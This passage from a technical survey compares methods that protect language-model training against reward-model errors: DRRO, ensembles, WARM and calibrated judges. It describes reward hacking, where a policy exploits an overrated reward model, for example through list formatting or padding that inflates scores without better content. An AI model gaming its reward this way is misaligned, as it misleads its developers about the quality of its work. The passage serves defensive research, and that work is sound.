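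Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $\delta=2$. DRO gives the top two answers probabilities of 50% each, while DRRO gives them 75% and 25%. If the scores are correct, the expected rewards are 1.5 for DRO and 1.75 for DRRO. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO never does worse than DRO when the learned reward ranks every answer correctly. The theorem doesn't cover wrong rankings, which are the more worrying case.

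A language model can't list every possible answer, so the practical version adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards. The bonus is larger for sampled answers that score well and the policy rarely gives. The budget $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The extra calculation is negligible because training already produces the necessary scores and probabilities.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on HH-RLHF prompts and used a second, larger reward model as the gold reward. The training reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold reward, averaged over five seeds, and the gain in training reward at that peak.

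| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | Gain in training reward |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO with a smoothed bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| DRRO with the bonus given to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus a disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

DRRO's best version gained 13% more than GRPO, while DRO did worse than ordinary PPO. The simpler version of DRRO also did worse than GRPO, so the result depends on details of the method. The researchers used the gold reward model to set the initial budget and tune other settings, which a developer without one can't do. The policy was also very small, and no humans judged its answers.

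Both ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO, whereas ensembles clearly helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. These results show that an ensemble isn't guaranteed to improve a policy, though they don't directly contradict each other, because the models, data and training methods differed.

DRRO's bonus also doesn't identify unreliable scores. It spreads the policy over several high-scoring answers, which helps if only one of them is overrated. If the reward model overrates every list, and all the high-scoring answers are lists, spreading the probability among them won't help.

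### Calibrated probabilities from a judge

A calibrated reward accounts for uncertainty through the score. If the judge gives many answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. A doubtful answer then gets a middling reward without a separate penalty. Each score equals the average gold reward of the answers that receive it, so as long as the calibration holds, selecting high-scoring answers does not systematically overestimate their gold reward, which was the selection effect described earlier.

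Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge produces this probability in three steps:

1. It reads the problem and the answer, then a question such as whether the final answer is correct. A trained output layer gives each option a probability in one pass, without generating any text.
2. It repeats the question with the options in reverse order and averages the probabilities, because the order can influence the result.
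3. It adjusts the average $p$ with a two-parameter formula known as Platt scaling, $r=\sigma\bigl(a\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}+b\bigr)$.

If the two orders give 0.9 and 0.7, for example, the average is 0.8. With $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, the final reward is 0.71. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers that four other language models wrote to mathematics problems, and kept both values fixed during training.

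They measured calibration by grouping answers with similar predicted probabilities and comparing each group's average prediction with the share of its answers that were correct. On 25,600 answers from the policy during training, the average difference was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge built on the same base model. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy didn't appear to be exploiting the judge.

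The calibration carried over to other subjects, but not equally well. Without new labels, the mathematics adjustment lowered the judge's calibration error on general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code. It raised the ordinary judge's error on all four. But only 74% of the code answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct. The judge reads code without running it, so it can easily miss a failure on an unusual input. Fitting $a$ and $b$ on 100 labelled code answers reduced the average error from 0.142 to 0.090.

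As the floor-and-ceiling experiment showed, the judge became overconfident when training used only hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend refitting the adjustment on about 100 labelled hard answers, but they didn't train a policy with the refitted adjustment.

Platt scaling with a positive $a$ corrects the size of the rewards but can't change which of two answers scores higher. Averaging over option orders can change this. The benefit of calibration also depends on the algorithm, because ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would enlarge the small updates that an uncertain judge produces.

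A single probability also can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A judge might output 0.5 because half the readers would reject the answer, or because it can't verify a proof. This matters little for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but more for open-ended writing.

### Cost, protection and lost improvement

No experiment has compared all these methods on the same policy, so the table below summarizes their strengths and weaknesses without ranking them.

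| Method | Extra cost | Main protection | Improvement it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with different pretraining, averaged | Very high unless suitable pretrained models already exist | Errors that depend on pretraining or fine-tuning | Little |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning, averaged | Several fine-tuning runs and several scores per answer | Errors that depend on fine-tuning | Little |
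| Minimum, or mean minus standard deviation | None beyond the ensemble | Answers on which members disagree | Good answers that are unfamiliar |
| WARM | Several fine-tuning runs, one score per answer | Errors that few runs learn | Little |
| Variance or quantile head | Small, but may need ratings | Answers on which people disagree | Good answers that are divisive |
| Variance-aware PPO | Several heads or models | Large moves towards uncertain answers | Gains from uncertain answers |
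| DRRO | Almost none | Relying on one overrated answer | Some probability goes to lower-scoring answers |
| Calibrated judge | A large judge and 100 or more labels | Overconfident scores | Little, while the calibration holds |

For most developers, averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models is a sensible first choice, because scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. An ensemble is also worth testing if pretrained models from different families are available. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores is the safest way to start, and penalizing disagreement between its models makes sense only with evidence that disagreement predicts errors.

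A developer can look for that evidence before training. People or a checker label several hundred pairs of the policy's own answers, and each member of the ensemble scores both answers in every pair. For each pair, the developer calculates the mean gap between the two scores and the standard deviation of the gap across members. Among pairs with similar mean gaps, the ensemble should rank a smaller share correctly when the standard deviation is high. If it doesn't, subtracting the standard deviation will reduce the policy's improvement without protecting it from errors in the reward.

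This check can't detect errors that all the members share, so the developer also needs answers designed to expose them. For example, the developer can rewrite 100 answers as lists, or pad them with repetition, without improving the content. If every member scores the rewritten answers higher and their disagreement stays low, no rule for combining their scores will stop the policy from learning to write this way. The reward models then need the rewritten answers, labelled by people, as training data.
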